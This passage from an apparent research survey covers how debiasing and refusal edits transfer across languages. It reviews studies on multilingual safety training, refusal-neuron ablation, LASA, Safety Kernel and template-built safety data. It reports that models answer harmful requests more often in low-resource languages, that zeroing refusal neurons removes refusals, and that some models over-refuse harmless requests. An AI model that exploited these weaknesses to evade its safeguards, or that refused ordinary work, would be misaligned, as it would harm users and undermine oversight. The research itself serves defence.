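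Several edits also made the model worse at translating sentences about women, probably because German and Czech grammar makes it hard to avoid choosing a gender. Without evidence of gender, a model can write "they" in English, but in German it usually has to write *der* or *die* and may default to the masculine. Protecting more of the factual gender information reduced this problem in Czech, where the male–female gap fell from 14.6 to 7.2.

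### Spanish tables and Finnish pilots

Removing the concept of gender from a model could cause errors in Spanish sentences that have nothing to do with people. The noun *mesa* ("table") is feminine, so "the red table" is *la mesa roja*. If the edit also removed the information needed for agreement, the model might write *el mesa rojo*. Brinkmann and colleagues found gender features that many languages share, which makes such errors more plausible.

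Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate the grammatical gender of nouns such as *mesa* ("table"). They placed about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things in neutral sentences and subtracted the average feminine vector from the average masculine one. Removing the resulting direction eliminated 96–99% of the measured gender difference between these nouns but preserved 76–92% of the difference between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*. So grammatical gender and the gender of people seem partly separable.

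The measurement is not entirely clear, because one of the paper's descriptions would automatically make both differences zero. The models also don't generate text, so the experiment can't show whether *la mesa roja* would survive the removal of social gender. The translation results from Limisiewicz and colleagues give a weak hint of damage. After the edit, a score based on matching sequences of letters fell from 58.1 to 54.8 for translations into German, from 53.8 to 49.9 into Czech, and by at most half a point into English. Wrong endings would lower this score, but so would other mistakes, and Limisiewicz and colleagues didn't count agreement errors.

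Finnish, by contrast, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the edit has no choice of pronoun to balance in *Myyjä nauroi, koska hän…* ("The salesperson laughed because he/she…"). The model may still assign a higher probability to *Robert on lentäjä* ("Robert is a pilot") than to *Olivia on lentäjä*. Some occupation words are also gendered, such as *lakimies* ("lawyer", literally "law man"). Testing the model on the name-based sentences by Steinborn and colleagues could show whether an English edit changes these associations, but no study seems to have done this.

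### Debiasing in Thai and Indonesian

The closest evidence comes from Thai and Indonesian, which also have pronouns that don't specify gender. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) applied several debiasing methods to XLM-RoBERTa using only English text. One retrained the model on sentences with words such as "businessman" and "businesswoman" swapped. Another used such swaps to find a bias direction and removed it from the final layer. This second method is ablation rather than a lasting edit, because it is applied while the model runs.

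| Reduction in bias | English | Russian | Chinese | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on swapped words | 12.7% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Removing a direction | 22.4% | 23.9% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 34.3% |

For retraining, the languages rank exactly by their share of Common Crawl, from 46% for English to 0.4% for Thai. This supports the training-data explanation, but Indonesian and Thai, which rank last, are also the only two of the languages whose pronouns don't specify gender, so the order also fits the grammatical one. The results of removing a direction follow neither pattern. The large effect in Thai may partly come from lost information, since the bias score falls whenever the model treats two sentences more alike, for any reason.

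Zhou and Lu suggest that Russian grammar strengthens gender bias, because past-tense verbs show the subject's gender, as in *on govoril* ("he spoke") and *ona govorila* ("she spoke"). Their scores don't consistently support this. Before debiasing, Russian had the highest gender bias of the five languages in Gemma 3 but the lowest in XLM-RoBERTa. They also machine-translated the test sentences, so the sentences in some Thai and Indonesian pairs may have become identical, and such pairs would count as unbiased.

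The reductions in the table combine gender with race, nationality and religion, which these languages express mainly through vocabulary. Separate results for each category would help distinguish the two explanations. If grammar matters, English debiasing should work less well for gender than for religion in Thai and Indonesian, but not in Russian. If the amount of text matters instead, the reductions for gender and religion in each language should fall short of those in English by about the same amount.

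## Methods meant to make safety hold in every language

In 2026, researchers published several methods for making models refuse harmful requests in languages where models often comply. The method they choose depends on what they think is wrong. The refusal signal may be too weak outside English, safety training may be tied to the wording of a few languages, safety data may be missing, or the tools may be built around English.

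### Strengthening a weak signal

The simplest fix is to add the English refusal direction while the model processes another language. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that this restored refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method uses no text in those languages, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.35 points. Oppong and colleagues found very little of the English refusal signal in Hausa, but they did not try steering.

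The paper also gives a rule for predicting when steering will fail. Steering has little effect if the rate before steering is below 15%, and the opposite of the intended effect if that rate is above 60%. Ivanova's results don't fit this rule. Her model refused only about one in ten harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which is outside the 15–60% range whether we count answers or refusals. Yet adding the English direction more than halved its harmful answers.

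Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, strengthen the signal permanently by training what they call safety pathways:

1. Find the neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward networks) that contribute most to refusing 802 harmful requests. Discard those that contribute most to answering 1,000 ordinary ones.
2. Link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changes the other.
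3. Do this for English and nine other languages, and find the links that each language shares with English.
4. Train the model on harmful requests with safe answers, in English and in translation, but change only the weights that belong to the English pathways. These are less than 1% of the total.

The shared links affect refusals. When Miao and colleagues replaced the activations at these links with their averages on ordinary requests, Qwen3-8B answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 33%. When they did the same to a random set of the same size, the model answered 32%.

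After training, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered in one benchmark fell from 24% to 1%, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. In Swahili it fell from 49% to 1%. The table gives the same measure for a second benchmark, MultiJail, averaged over twelve languages.

| Model | Before training | After training random links | After training safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
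| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

In Llama, most of the improvement must have come from the training data, since random links did nearly as well. The choice of weights mattered much more in the other two models, although a standard training method that doesn't use pathways also reached 2.5% in Gemma.

Miao and colleagues tested unseen languages by leaving one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. Across the five languages omitted, the average rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Transfer from English alone was weaker. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of the MultiJail requests after training on English data, compared with 8% when the data included translations.

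They also measured wrong refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless English requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. After training, the rate of wrong refusals fell in Llama (from 6.4% to 4.0%) and Gemma (from 0.8% to 0.4%), but rose in Qwen (from 1.6% to 5.6%). The models rarely refused exam questions in other languages, but these seldom sound dangerous, so we don't know how often the trained models refuse harmless requests in Swahili or Bengali.

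*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) also starts from a small set of safety neurons, but it calculates the weight changes directly instead of training the model.

### Attaching refusal to meaning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, argue that models learn to understand many languages but learn to refuse mainly in the languages of their safety training. Their remedy is to detect harm at the layer where language matters least:

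1. Give the model the same requests in several languages. At each layer, compute one silhouette score with the activations grouped by request, and another with them grouped by language.
2. Choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most. In Llama-3.1-8B this is layer 14 of 32.
3. Train a small classifier at that layer to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, Chinese and Korean.
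4. When the classifier detects harm, insert a sentence telling the model to refuse in the user's language. Train the model to answer accordingly.

Yang and colleagues tested ten languages, seven of which were not in the safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered in three of those seven, averaged over two benchmarks. The middle column is for models trained with the same method but without the classifier.

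| Model and language | Untreated | Trained without classifier | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 52% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 52% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Thai | 22% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 71% | 65% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 39.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Thai | 10% | 3% | 2.5% |

The classifier made the largest difference for Qwen in Swahili. In Thai, ordinary training in the other three languages was almost enough, as we would expect if refusal depends little on grammar.

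The choice of layer mattered. With the classifier at its last layer, Llama answered 8.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 4.4% without any classifier. LASA also relies on the model's existing understanding of a language and can't make up for gaps in it. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on general knowledge questions in Swahili, then levelled off.

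It also has trouble with implied meaning. When Yang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with emojis that closely matched the original words, the model answered 3% of them. It answered 11% when the emojis only hinted at the meaning, while one of the ordinary training methods kept the rate at 4%. A concept that a language leaves to context might cause similar trouble, because the model has to infer it too.

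In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared target without using English as the reference. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they listed the 5,000 neurons that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, then kept only the neurons on all six lists. This "kernel" made up 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3-8B. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful requests answered from 16% to 69%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18%.

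Xie and colleagues then trained models while allowing changes only to the kernel's outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 26.5% to 5.3%. In five languages they hadn't used to find the kernel (Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian), it fell from 18.7% to 4.8%. Unrestricted training lowered the rate slightly more, to 4.7%, but reduced maths accuracy from 47% to 38%, whereas training only the kernel left it at 46%. Training an equal number of neurons chosen using English alone lowered the rate to 6.8%, so using six languages to choose them helped only a little.

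Both methods preserved general ability fairly well, but neither paper reports how often models wrongly refused harmless requests. A model that refused every request containing the word "kill" would do well on their safety tests.

### Making more data from templates

Developers could avoid relying on transfer if they had enough safety data in every language. Translating harmful requests automatically is difficult because the translating model often refuses. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, get around this with templates:

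1. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps, such as "illicit substance".
2. It translates the remaining text, which is now harmless, and a second model checks the translation.
3. The first model fills the gaps in the target language with harmful terms, harmless ones, or names of local groups and events.
4. The second model checks each result.

Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. The same template produces both harmful and harmless requests, so the two kinds are closely matched. They report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced refusals of harmless requests outside English.

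They also made a test set in 60 languages from 200 other requests. The table shows unsafe answers to three versions of these requests, and how often each model refused harmless ones.

| Model | English originals | Translated | With local references | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
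| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have missed the problem, while Llama was least safe in English. GPT-OSS-20B hardly ever answered a harmful request, but it also refused almost a third of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

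A word inserted into a template may need a different form to fit the gap, as with Finnish *Roomassa* ("in Rome"). Neuwinger and colleagues let the model inflect the words it inserts and rephrase the text around local references. In a sample covering 11 languages, experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness.

### Rebuilding tools made for English

*Multilingual Steering by Design* tests whether training sparse autoencoders on several languages makes them work better outside English. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained one set of autoencoders on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in several languages, keeping the design and amount of text the same.

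They then steered the models towards a chosen output language. Instead of finding the best layer by trial and error, they calculate it in advance:

1. At each layer, compute a direction for each of 21 languages, as the difference between its mean activation and that of the other languages.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of directions, and put the results in a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
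3. Measure how much the directions have in common by the share of the largest eigenvalue, f = λ_max / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Measure how distinct they are by s = 1 − f.
4. Choose a layer where f and s are equal, so that one common component accounts for half of the variation.

The reasoning is that steering needs both features specific to the target language and the shared structure that lets the model keep the content of the text. In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders outperformed the English ones on every measure of translation and summarisation, including whether the output was in the right language. The gains in Llama were smaller.

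*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) also finds autoencoder features useful outside English. Strengthening three features associated with the language of the question improved Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy on three multilingual benchmarks. Simply scaling the activations had almost no effect. The gain on maths problems was much smaller.

Neither study tested refusals. An autoencoder only helps find features, so a developer would still have to find safety features in each language and check that using them doesn't change the output language, as it did in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's experiments.

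### Would these methods help with differences in grammar?

None of these studies grouped its languages by how they encode a concept. Doing so would have shown little about refusal, because no known grammar marks it. Success with refusal in Thai or Swahili therefore doesn't show that a method would work for concepts that some grammars mark, such as tense, politeness or evidentiality.

Reasoning is a similar case. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) studied syllogisms, where models often confuse a believable conclusion with a valid one. For example, "All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. Therefore penguins are birds" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would imply that egg-laying snakes are birds. Steering built in English improved reasoning in other languages, so differences in grammar didn't block the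 transfer. But no widely used language is known to have a verb ending that means "this follows logically", so the argument from grammar doesn't predict failure here either.

The choice between Turkish *geldi* (witnessed) and *gelmiş* (not witnessed) would be a harder test. Several of the methods could make this distinction harder to preserve:

- Training only English pathways may leave out the weights that make the choice.
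- LASA uses the layer where translations are most alike, which may be where the two Turkish sentences are hardest to tell apart.
- The Safety Kernel keeps only neurons that matter in all its languages, so it would drop a neuron that responds only to Turkish endings.

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to represent the same prompt similarly in different languages. This makes sense for refusal, because a harmful request should get the same treatment in every language. But training a model this way on *geldi*, *gelmiş* and their shared English translation could blur a difference that Turkish readers rely on.

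Templates and multilingual autoencoders are more promising. A template with a gap for the verb could produce many Turkish pairs that differ only in the ending, though native speakers would have to check which endings suit the context. Turkish is also one of the 21 languages in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, so multilingual autoencoders might already contain a feature for evidentiality. Nobody seems to have looked for one, and the best layer for choosing an output language may not be the best for evidentiality.

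### A checking procedure for developers

Suppose a developer uses a model to assess job applications and removes an English gender direction so that the model treats men and women alike. Before relying on this removal in other languages, the developer could check whether it works there in four steps.

1. Classify how each language encodes the concept: grammatically, lexically or through context. If no grammar marks the concept, as with refusal, the developer can skip this comparison and choose languages by how much training text they have.
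2. Choose languages of each encoding type, including some with little training text. The four languages below all use Latin letters, and each row contains two related languages.

| | More training text | Less training text |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" differ | German | Icelandic |
| One word for both | Turkish | Turkmen |

3. Compare the English direction with several random directions and with one computed in the target language. The developer should choose the layer on separate examples, then measure how much the model's assessment changes when a woman's name replaces a man's.
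4. Have native speakers score the output without knowing which direction produced it. They should judge whether the text is fair, grammatical and otherwise unchanged. Automatic scoring is least reliable where it is most needed. In Yang and colleagues' check of 20 answers per language, GPT-4o's safety verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average but only 80% of the time in Swahili.

If the English direction works in German and Icelandic but not in Turkish and Turkmen, grammar is a plausible cause. If it works in German and Turkish but not in Icelandic and Turkmen, a lack of training text is more likely. If a direction built from Turkish examples also fails in Turkish, the English examples can't be the only problem. If random directions work equally well, the improvement has nothing to do with gender.

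The developer should also repeat the usual safety tests with jailbreaks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering meant to reduce wrong refusals. With every method tested, the models kept their general ability and still refused plainly harmful requests, but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.
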